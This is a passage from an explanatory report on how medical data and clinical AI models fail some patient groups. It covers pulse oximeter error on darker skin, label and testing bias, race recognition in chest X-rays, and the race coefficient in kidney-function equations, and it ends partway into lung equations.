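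Tests for single harmful variants have a similar problem. In patients tested for inherited heart muscle disease, laboratories found a harmful or probably harmful variant in 29.0% of White patients and 18.4% of patients from under-represented minorities. Results were inconclusive for 24.6% of White patients and 39.8% of minority patients. The true frequency of inherited disease may differ between the groups, but laboratories are also more likely to be unsure about a variant that rarely appears in their reference data.

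Newer data have helped but have not closed the gap. The Global Biobank Meta-analysis Initiative now links 21 collections with 2.6 million participants on four continents, according to *Integrating Single‐Cell Transcriptome‐Wide Mendelian Randomization and Differentially Expressed Gene Analyses*. PRIMED, a US-funded consortium, found that training a score on several ancestries and then adjusting it for the population that will use it improves accuracy in under-represented groups. But Pomales-Matos and colleagues also describe scores for congenital heart disease that drew on the most diverse participants available. A higher score was associated with 1.65 times the odds of disease in people of European ancestry, 2.75 times in South Asians and only 1.16 times in people of African ancestry.

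### Hospital records and people who rarely see a doctor

Celi and colleagues found that clinical AI datasets come mostly from the United States and China. Health systems with little money often cannot afford to digitise and organise their records, so their patients do not appear in research data. Da Silva and colleagues, writing for the Pan American Health Organization, note that Latin America also imports many of its medical devices and AI tools, often without testing them on local patients.

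Medical datasets also have large gaps in their coverage of the United States. MIMIC's chest X-rays come from the same Boston hospital as its intensive care records, and CheXpert, another widely used collection, comes from a hospital in Stanford. Together, they include almost no patients treated outside Massachusetts and California. University hospitals like these have the staff to prepare data for release, and they treat more complicated cases than small-town clinics do.

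Even a dataset designed to be diverse can lose people when researchers filter it for analysis. *Genetic underpinnings of the heterogeneous impact of obesity on lipid levels and cardiovascular disease* started with 147,327 volunteers from All of Us and excluded those with too short a medical record or too few visits, which left 99,409. This rule makes sense because a missing diagnosis means little if a person has hardly ever seen a doctor. But it removed about a third of the sample, and it probably excluded more of the people who are uninsured, have recently immigrated or live far from a clinic.

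Datasets on children are usually small. Verhoeven, Bouisaghouane and Hulscher (2025), in *Explainable AI*, note that many rely on specialist hospitals, where severe cases are over-represented, and that some studies exclude children with other illnesses. Some research collections exclude older people by design. UK Biobank, for example, recruited nobody over 69, although many of the diseases it is used to study are most common after that age.

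Disabled people are harder to count because many datasets do not record disability. A person with limited mobility may be unable to travel to a trial's screening appointment, and will then be missing from any dataset built on that trial. When a dataset omits a characteristic, bias related to it also goes unchecked. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes* describes a review of 91 studies that looked for bias in clinical models. Nearly two-thirds examined race, but few examined income or language.

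### Why matching the population is not enough

A dataset can have the same mix of people as the country and still be too small to show whether a model works for everyone. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and a disease affects one person in 1,000. A representative sample of 100,000 people will contain 1,000 members of the group, and about one of them will have the disease.

If *g* is the group's share of the population, *p* is the share of its members with the disease, and a team needs *n* cases, the sample must contain about

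*N* = *n* / (*g* × *p*)

people. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 62 cases. In this example, that means a sample of 6.2 million.

*Genome-wide association for sarcoidosis identifies novel risk loci* studied an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The data included 7,559 European patients with the disease, 1,880 African patients and only 220 East Asian patients, although there were 177,667 East Asian participants without it. The study found 19 regions of DNA linked to sarcoidosis in people of European ancestry and two in people of African ancestry.

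The solution is to search for cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a general sample. Daneshjou and colleagues did this by searching Stanford's records for biopsies from Black, Hispanic and Latino patients. Researchers can use a set built this way to measure sensitivity, but not positive predictive value in ordinary use, because they set the proportion of patients with cancer.

### What broad categories hide

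Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% for 800 patients from one community and 50% for 200 patients from another. If the dataset records all of them as "Asian", the model's overall sensitivity for them is 82%, and nobody can tell from the data that it misses half the cases in the smaller community.

Genetic studies often use categories this broad. The "African" group in the counts by Pomales-Matos and colleagues combines people from sub-Saharan Africa with African Americans and Afro-Caribbean people, although Africa has more genetic diversity than any other continent. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* reports that the typical number of ancestry categories in heart disease studies has nearly tripled in four years, though critics say the categories mask other differences. *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies*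 (2026) recommends also recording details such as country of origin.

Narrower categories contain fewer patients, so the results for each are less certain. Dataset makers should still record the narrower categories, because an analyst can merge small groups later but cannot split a group whose members all have the same label.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

The international project STANDING Together has tried to make such gaps visible. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who make datasets and 11 for people who use them.

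Makers of medical datasets should say where the data came from, which groups are present, which are missing and why. They should explain how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, whether they merged any categories, and how many entries are marked "unknown" or "other". They should also describe anything in the collection process that could have excluded people, such as a questionnaire available in only one language.

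Users should decide before testing which groups a system might fail, then report its performance in each group with a margin of error. They should also search for failures in groups they had not thought of, and disclose any attempt to change how performance differs between groups. The recommendations do not endorse a method for making such changes, because researchers still disagree about which methods are valid.

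The project reports input from more than 350 people in 58 countries, including countries where someone only looked at a draft on the website. The people who voted on the recommendations came from 25 countries. In the first round 194 people voted, and in the second 106 did. At a meeting in Birmingham, 26 people settled the final wording.

There is little evidence of uptake so far. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, but they don't say how many datasets follow them. They say that developers lack practical tools for following the recommendations and that full compliance could be expensive. Laws helped write the recommendations, so she has no obvious reason to understate their success. The recommendations also date from before ChatGPT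 was widely used, and Alderman says in the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* that they will need to change as the technology does.

A dataset with almost no dark-skinned patients can still meet every recommendation for dataset makers, as long as they document the gap. The documentation helps a hospital decide whether to trust a model trained on the data, but someone still has to find and pay for the missing images.

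### Privacy and the need to record who patients are

Recording more about patients makes them easier to identify. Even without names, a dataset may include only one 84-year-old woman from a small ethnic group with a rare disease, and anyone who knows her could recognize her and read the rest of her record. Linking several datasets increases the risk. In some countries, a leaked record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Some European countries avoid collecting ethnicity data for historical reasons.

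Alderman and colleagues reply that without this information nobody can tell whether a group is missing or whether a system fails it. They recommend that dataset makers assess the risk of identification and, if it is too high, publish totals for each group instead of details about each person. Daneshjou and colleagues released photographs labelled with skin type. To reduce the risk of identification, four dermatologists checked the images for full faces, recognisable tattoos and unusual jewellery, and the team cropped them where necessary.

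Totals can show that a dataset has 48 cancers on dark skin, but a developer cannot calculate how many of those a model finds without knowing which images they are. A hospital can instead keep the records, run the developer's model itself and release only the sensitivity for each group. This works provided that no group is so small that its result reveals something about one patient.

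## Measurements and labels that fail some patients more often

A dataset can include every group in the right proportions and still produce a flawed model if the values recorded for some patients are wrong. The error may come from an instrument, a doctor's diagnosis, or a decision not to test someone. The best-studied case among instruments is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying.

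### How a pulse oximeter works

An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a fingertip. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs the two differently depending on whether it is holding oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the sensor has a small pulsing part and a large steady part. The device calculates

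*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts *R* into an oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

In theory, skin colour doesn't affect *R*, because skin that blocks half the red light halves both the pulsing and the steady part. But the light source and the manufacturer's software can make readings depend on pigment, according to Sinaki and colleagues (2022), in *Ethnic disparities in publicly-available pulse oximetry databases*. For example, a red light-emitting diode produces a narrow range of wavelengths, and the skin pigment melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood may have a slightly different colour in darker skin.

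Da Silva and colleagues say the problem arose because manufacturers calibrated the devices on too few kinds of people. But Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which reproduces a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, reports no consensus among specialists on how skin affects the readings or why only some devices seem to have the problem.

### What studies of oximeters have found

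In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with the oxygen in arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. They defined hidden hypoxaemia as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. At their hospital, it occurred in 11.7% of readings in that range from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) found a similar gap on general wards for US veterans.

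In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured the skin colour of 903 intensive care patients in England with a spectrophotometer, because race is a crude stand-in for it. They tested five cheap pulse oximeter models that the National Health Service had sent to people with Covid-19. At the same true oxygen saturation, all five read an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin.

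That difference matters because the health service had told people to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, depending on the model, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for a patient with light skin and in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for a patient with dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

A small shift has such a large effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of them will be above 94%. If the device reads 1 point too high on average, about 31% will be. The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy hardly registers this change:

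root mean square error = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

It rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. As in England, oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin, here by about 0.5 points. Because the oximeters typically read 1.7 points too low, this difference brought the average reading on dark skin closer to the truth, but it also made falsely high readings, the dangerous kind, more likely.

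It is uncertain how much harm these errors have done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found that patients with hidden hypoxaemia fared worse than those without it, but that the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about whether the condition's effects differ by race.

### What regulators ask for

In 2013, the FDA recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy adults, including at least two with dark skin. Only 25% of its clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters*. The current international standard requires testing on only ten people and has no rule about skin tone.

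A draft that the FDA published in 2025, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would raise the number of volunteers to 150, a quarter of them with dark skin. For saturations of 85% and above, the average error would have to differ by less than 1.5 points between light and dark skin. Martin and colleagues think this limit may be too loose, because their study found large gaps in missed cases even with differences of that size or smaller. Lipnick and colleagues add that manufacturers could still warm volunteers' hands, which improves the signal and may hide differences between skin colours. They also worry that larger trials will raise prices and drive some manufacturers out of the market.

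The guidance would not be legally binding even when final. In October 2026, the FDA put it on its second-tier list of documents to finalise in the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency publishes documents on that list if resources permit.

### How a wrong reading gets into a model

Hospital AI systems often use oxygen saturation as an input. Suppose that, among patients with a reading of 94%, 4% of White patients and 12% of Black patients have dangerously low oxygen. A model that is given only the reading and trained on equal numbers of Black and White patients will predict an 8% risk for everyone with that reading. Training it on more patients in the same proportions will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too high for White patients and too low for Black patients.

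*Bias in vital signs?* (2025) shows that models can predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC was 0.60 when the oxygen values came from an arterial line instead. This comparison does not measure how much oximeter readings worsen medical predictions.

A device's reading can also serve as a model's label. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing, with oximeter readings treated as the correct values. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black participants than for White participants, while the network's estimates for the two groups were closer. If the network was right, a test against the oximeter would count its better estimates for Black participants as errors. But the network might have produced similar values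 only because breathing carries little information about small differences in oxygen. Only blood samples could distinguish between these explanations.

In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards the condition's severity only if the oximeter shows a 4% fall in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of two large US cohorts. The share of disturbances that met this rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring based on heart rate showed no comparable gap.

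An error that was the same at every oxygen level would cancel out when a clinic measured a fall. The undercount therefore suggests an error that grows as oxygen drops, which earlier oximeter research has also found. But airflow and heart rate do not measure oxygen directly, so it may really have fallen less in the Black participants. If the oximeter is at fault, the effect on diagnosis could be large. The usual cutoff for moderate apnoea is 15 disturbances an hour. If a patient had 18 countable disturbances an hour and a fifth were missed, the count would be 14.4. The apnoea would be recorded as mild, and a model trained on such records would learn to make the same error.

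### When labels repeat doctors' mistakes

Many labels are diagnoses, which can be wrong more often in one group even if every instrument works. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, point out that doctors' judgement and a clinic's resources can influence which diagnosis is recorded. This is label error, which differs from choosing a poor target such as cost because the team has chosen the right quantity but recorded it wrongly.

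Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a certain disease. Doctors miss 10% of the cases in group A and 30% of those in group B. A model then learns to reproduce the doctors' diagnoses perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diagnosed by doctors | 900 | 700 |
| Flagged by the model | 900 | 700 |
| Sensitivity, judged by doctors' diagnoses | 100% | 100% |
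| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

A test against the doctors' diagnoses gives the model a perfect score in both groups. If a better model found all 1,000 cases in each group, the same test would count 100 of them as false alarms in group A and 300 in group B, and a team might reject the model for treating group B unfairly.

Most real models estimate a risk and do not copy each diagnosis. If doctors miss cases at random within each group, and the model can tell the groups apart, it learns

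predicted risk = (share of cases doctors find in that group) × true risk

A patient with a true risk of 20% then gets a predicted risk of 18% in group A but 14% in group B. With a threshold of 15%, the system flags the patient only in group A. The model still ranks patients correctly within each group, so calculating the AUC separately for each group would not reveal the fault. This helps explain why flipped labels did so much damage in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues.

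### Patients nobody tested

A doctor orders a test when something looks suspicious, and the patient must be able to get to it and sometimes pay for it. The outcome is therefore known only for people who were tested, a problem called selective labels. In the next example, the test is always right and the disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors test fewer people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
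|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 200 | 60 |
| Positive tests | 60 | 30 |
| Apparent rate if untested patients count as healthy | 6% | 3% |
| Apparent rate among tested patients only | 30% | 50% |

If a team treats untested patients as healthy, group B seems to have half as much disease as group A. If it excludes them, group B seems to have much more. Both estimates are wrong, and a larger dataset collected the same way would produce the same errors. Group B's 50% positive rate is still a useful warning, because a high rate in one group can mean that its members have to look sicker before anyone tests them.

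Of the 690 clinical decision instruments that Obra and colleagues reviewed, 177 (26%) depended on following patients up after their first visit to learn their outcomes. Fifty-three of these required phone calls or visits, and another 17 combined such contact with searches of records. People are harder to reach if they lack a reliable phone or transport, or don't share a language with the staff contacting them. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, left out patients they could not contact. The developers of a stroke scale filled in assumed values for such patients.

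Searching records avoids the phone calls, but a patient who moves or changes doctors may have records in several systems that do not exchange data. If a second hospital treats a heart attack, the first hospital's records may still show no heart attack. Obra and colleagues counted designs that could introduce bias but did not test whether the resulting instruments work worse for poorer patients.

When a blood test is missing from a model's input data, the doctor may have seen no need for it or the patient may have been unable to attend. Filling the gap with an average value treats both cases alike. Routine measurements may be less affected. In *Bias in vital signs?*, the frequency of vital-sign measurements predicted patients' ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.57, little better than guessing. Staff measure vital signs in nearly every hospital patient, whereas scans and specialist tests depend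 much more on individual decisions.

### The dispute over chest X-ray models

Label error is also central to an argument about one of the field's best-known findings. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the networks returned "no finding" for patients whose records listed a disease. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients insured through Medicaid. Rates were even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

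Both training and testing used labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in 2022 that such a test cannot distinguish a biased model from biased data. Suppose 100 patients in each group are listed as ill, but 5 of those in group A and 15 of those in group B are actually healthy. A model that is always right will label those healthy patients "no finding", so the test will make it appear to miss 5% of disease in group A and 15% in group B.

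A similar effect can occur when disease is less common in one group, because a model may give everyone in that group lower risk scores, including those who are sick. If the same threshold is used for all groups, the model then misses more disease in that group and raises fewer false alarms. The 2021 results partly fit this explanation, since the groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms.

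Glocker and colleagues tested the objection in 2023 by resampling the test images to make the groups more alike in age and disease prevalence. The gaps shrank but did not vanish. In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared newer chest X-ray models with board-certified radiologists and found that the models missed more disease in marginalised groups, particularly among Black women. The original labels therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern.

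The critics were right that the 2021 figures mixed several causes, but the later results suggest that some models also have a real fault. How much wrong labels contributed remains unclear, because these studies did not have an independent diagnosis, such as a CT scan, for every patient. A hospital may be able to fix the problem with a new threshold if the groups differ only in how common disease is, but a new threshold cannot correct wrong labels.

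### Better reference tests and new labels

The most direct remedy is to compare the record with something more reliable, which for oxygen is arterial blood. *BOLD* (2024) is a public dataset of 49,099 oximeter readings from US intensive care, each paired with an arterial blood sample taken within five minutes. Developers can use it to build and test corrections. But it also has selective labels, because it includes only patients whose doctors decided to draw arterial blood.

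*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that errors are more widely scattered in Black patients as well as higher on average, so subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would not be enough. Suppose a correction removes the average error in both groups but leaves standard deviations of 2 points in White patients and 3 in Black patients. At a true saturation of 86%, the chance of a reading above 90% is about 2% for a White patient and 9% for a Black patient. A higher alarm threshold for Black patients would catch more of these cases but would also cause more false alarms, and removing the extra scatter requires a better instrument.

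For diagnoses, a team can ask specialists to re-examine a random sample of records from each group, including patients marked healthy. In the earlier example, 1,000 "healthy" records from each group would contain about 11 missed cases in group A and 32 in group B. That implies roughly 100 and 300 missed cases among all the patients marked healthy, enough to reveal the gap without relabelling everyone. The specialists should not see the original diagnosis, and where possible they should have more information than the first doctor did, because a panel that looks at the same X-ray may repeat the same mistake.

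### Modelling who gets tested

When patients have no test result to re-examine, a team can estimate each person's chance of being tested and give more weight to tested patients who resemble many untested ones:

estimated number of cases = Σ *y*ᵢ / *e*(*x*ᵢ)

The sum covers only tested patients. *y*ᵢ is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, and *e*(*x*ᵢ) is the chance that a patient with record *x*ᵢ gets a test. If doctors test 100 of 400 patients with chest pain and 20 of the tests are positive, each tested patient counts as four, and the estimate is 80 cases. Developers can use the same weights in training.

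This works only if the record contains whatever influenced both the decision to test and the result. If doctors picked the 100 patients who looked palest, and nobody wrote that down, the true number is probably below 80. The estimate also becomes unstable when tests are rare, because one positive result from a patient with a 1% chance of being tested counts as 100 cases.

Testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors passed over avoids both problems. In the example with two groups, 200 extra tests in each would find about 10 cases in group A and 15 in group B, and the team could work out that the disease is about equally common in both. Random testing is reasonable when the test is cheap and safe, such as a blood test. When the test is risky, researchers can instead look for later events that do not depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as deaths in a national register.

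## Race and sex as inputs, open and hidden

In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, wrong labels did the most damage when a model could tell patient groups apart. Deleting race and sex from the inputs does not always prevent bias. The cost-based risk score had no field for race, and it still gave Black patients too few places.

### How other inputs reveal race

Suppose group B makes up 10% of the invented hospital network's patients, so the odds that a random patient belongs to it are 1 to 9. One patient's postcode is six times as common in group B as in group A. The patient's type of insurance is three times as common in group B, and so is a long gap between routine blood tests. If these facts are independent within each group, their effects on the odds multiply:

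1/9 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, although none of the three facts would reveal the group by itself. The patient's preferred language could raise the probability further. *Bias in vital signs?* showed that even heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings contain some information about the group. A language model can also infer race from a word in a prompt.

A model doesn't have to calculate this probability. If past patients with the same postcode, insurance and testing gap had fewer recorded illnesses, training will lower the predicted risk for the next such patient. The team could delete the postcode too, but postcodes may also reflect air pollution or distance to a hospital, which affect health.

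### Race in X-rays

Radiologists have long assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. When the researchers trained a network on one hospital's X-rays and tested it on another's, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. Networks also recognised race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

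The researchers then checked whether something simpler could explain these results.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.94 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |

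Degrading the images did not stop the networks from identifying race either. AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and was better than chance at 4 × 4. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole. Some filtered images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, yet the networks could still identify race from them. The result also held within a single hospital and on a single type of machine.

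These experiments show that no single factor on the list accounts for the signal, but a combination of many small differences might. A network trained on patients with the same mix of diseases in each racial group reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed to the signal, although this kind of matching usually leaves fewer images to train on, which could also lower the AUC. The study included Asian, Black and White patients but not Hispanic or Native American patients.

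### What the networks may be recognising

Part of the racial signal in chest X-rays comes from how hospitals take them. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings influenced race predictions in two large public collections. One such setting is the angle of the X-ray. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, and other patients from the back, standing up. In data reported in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' X-rays were taken from the front, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'.

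In the same paper, a generator exaggerated whatever made a network more confident that a patient was Black. Experts who viewed the altered images saw more conspicuous bones, lower collarbones and less upper lung volume. They warned that such differences may reflect unequal diagnosis of lung disease and unequal living conditions rather than ancestry.

*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race recognition largely to non-biological causes. Its method describes in words how two sets of images differ, which can suggest cues but cannot measure how much each contributes. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives a clearer result for heart ultrasound. It found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos but predicted race much less accurately, apparently by relying on known differences between the patient groups. Nobody has yet fully explained why race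 is so much easier to recognise in X-rays than in heart ultrasound.

### Learned shortcuts

A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. If it does, race may act as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical basis.

Suppose 30% of group A's X-rays at one hospital show a disease, compared with 10% of group B's. Two patients, one from each group, have the same shadow on the lung. This kind of shadow is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A model that recognises the groups will in effect start from each group's rate and multiply the odds by three. It gives the patient in group A a risk of 56% and the patient in group B a risk of 25%. If the threshold is 50%, it flags only the patient in group A.

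These risks are correct at that hospital. At a second hospital, where the disease affects 20% of both groups, both patients have a true risk of 43%. The model still predicts 56% and 25%, so both predictions are wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for such shortcuts in 3,456 models trained on the Boston chest X-rays. They varied the disease, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings. They measured how well each model's internal numbers predicted age, race or sex, and how much the model's rate of missed disease differed between groups. The two measures rose together, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they highlight. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between age groups.

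This correlation does not prove that the models used race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose disease and found that its internal numbers predicted race with an AUC of 0.64, far below that of networks trained to recognise race. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a diagnostic network as in one trained on everyday photographs. A diagnostic network that relied heavily on race should have contained more racial information.

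Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. If a model gets worse at finding glaucoma after a researcher removes its information about age, it may have used age as a shortcut, or the removal may have erased real signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, separated these explanations with a stricter test that paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within such pairs, so a model that used them only as shortcuts should do just as well on the pairs after that information is removed.

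Sharma tested six models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09 among all patients but did not detectably lower it among matched ones, which suggests the models used age and sex as shortcuts. The largest drop came from a dataset with only 79 pairs, matched on age alone. The test can also miss a weak biological link. When Sharma planted one, it appeared in one model as an AUC drop of only 0.004, below the 0.005 that the test can reliably detect.

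### Fairness that did not transfer

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and penalises the first whenever the second succeeds. The corrections worked at the original hospital. Standard models' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC. For X-rays with no disease, however, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration.

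The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. For 16 pairs of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, they checked whether models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. The correlation was fairly strong for eight pairs, weak for three and negative for five. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

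A model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy about equally often there. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

The researchers compared ways to choose a model using only data from the original hospital. Models whose internal numbers contained the least information about patients' characteristics had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original one. But only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the findings on race depend on a single pair of hospitals.

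Information about patients' characteristics is difficult to remove completely. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes a technique that hides it from simple linear models, but more flexible models could still recover some of it. Simpler steps help a little. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, which lowered the AUC for recognizing race from 0.62 to 0.59 at a second hospital and left diagnosis almost as accurate. Cropping did not affect race recognition at the original hospital.

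Some gaps may be fixable without a new model. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models. AUC did not differ significantly between groups in any model. At the shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6. The pattern appeared even when the image-processing part of the model was untrained, so learned shortcuts are unlikely to be its only cause.

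Setting a different threshold for each racial group could narrow the gap in missed disease between them, but the hospital would then be using race openly. Lotter instead set separate thresholds for different X-ray angles, which reduced the gap.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

Doctors have used race openly in medical equations for decades. The best-known example estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means weaker kidneys. For a man with a creatinine level *c* above 0.9 mg/dL, the standard 2009 equation was

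eGFR = 141 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if Black

The last factor raised every Black patient's result by 15.9%. The developers included it because Black participants in their data had higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle, a generalisation with little evidence behind it.

In the US, patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Consider a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 mg/dL.

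| Equation | eGFR | Can he start building up waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 17.9 | Yes |
| 2009, Black | 20.8 | No |
| 2021, any race | 19.1 | Yes |

Under the old equation, a Black patient's eGFR reached 20 only when the same formula without the coefficient would have given 17.3. If it was falling by 3 points a year, he had to wait about 11 months longer than a patient of another race with identical results. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants.

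To produce the 2021 equation, Inker and colleagues removed the coefficient and estimated the other numbers again from data on Black and non-Black participants together, which gave one formula for everybody. They then compared its results with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation had overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points, and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. For other participants, the median overestimate grew from 0.5 points to 3.9.

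For Black patients, the new equation's errors now tend to bring specialist care sooner instead of later, but the equation is not more accurate for everyone. The effect on medicines is harder to judge, because underestimating kidney function can make doses too low and overestimating it can make them too high. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations have called for race-free results in decisions about medicines as well.

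The equation still includes sex. A woman of 55 with the same creatinine level would have an eGFR of 14.3, compared with 19.1 for the man. Women produce less creatinine because they have less muscle on average, so the same level in the blood indicates weaker kidneys. This average can be wrong for a very muscular woman or a frail man. Laboratories can reduce the problem by measuring cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances was more accurate than one using creatinine alone and had smaller differences between racial groups.

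### What changed for kidney patients

In January 2023, the US transplant network told hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to credit them with the lost waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging two years each, according to the Associated Press. Waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney, so the credit moved these patients closer to a transplant. It did not increase the supply of kidneys, so some other patients will wait longer.

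The new equation made less difference to ordinary kidney care than to transplants. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of more than 547,000 adults at Stanford's clinics, which switched equations in December 2021. Over nearly two years, referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change for Black patients or for anyone else. The study compared care over time in one health system, partly during the pandemic, so it could have missed a small effect. But the contrast with transplants makes sense, because a transplant list has a fixed cut-off, whereas a doctor deciding on a referral also considers symptoms, other tests and whether the patient can get an appointment.

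Health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, reports McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*.

### Lung and heart equations

Lung tests compare the amount of air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations set a lower expected amount for Black patients. Suppose a patient blows out 3.0 litres. If the expected amount is 4.0 litres, the result is 75% of expected, but if the equation lowers the expected amount to 3.5 litres because the patient is Black, the result is 86%. A clinic that investigates results below 80% would follow up only in the first case.

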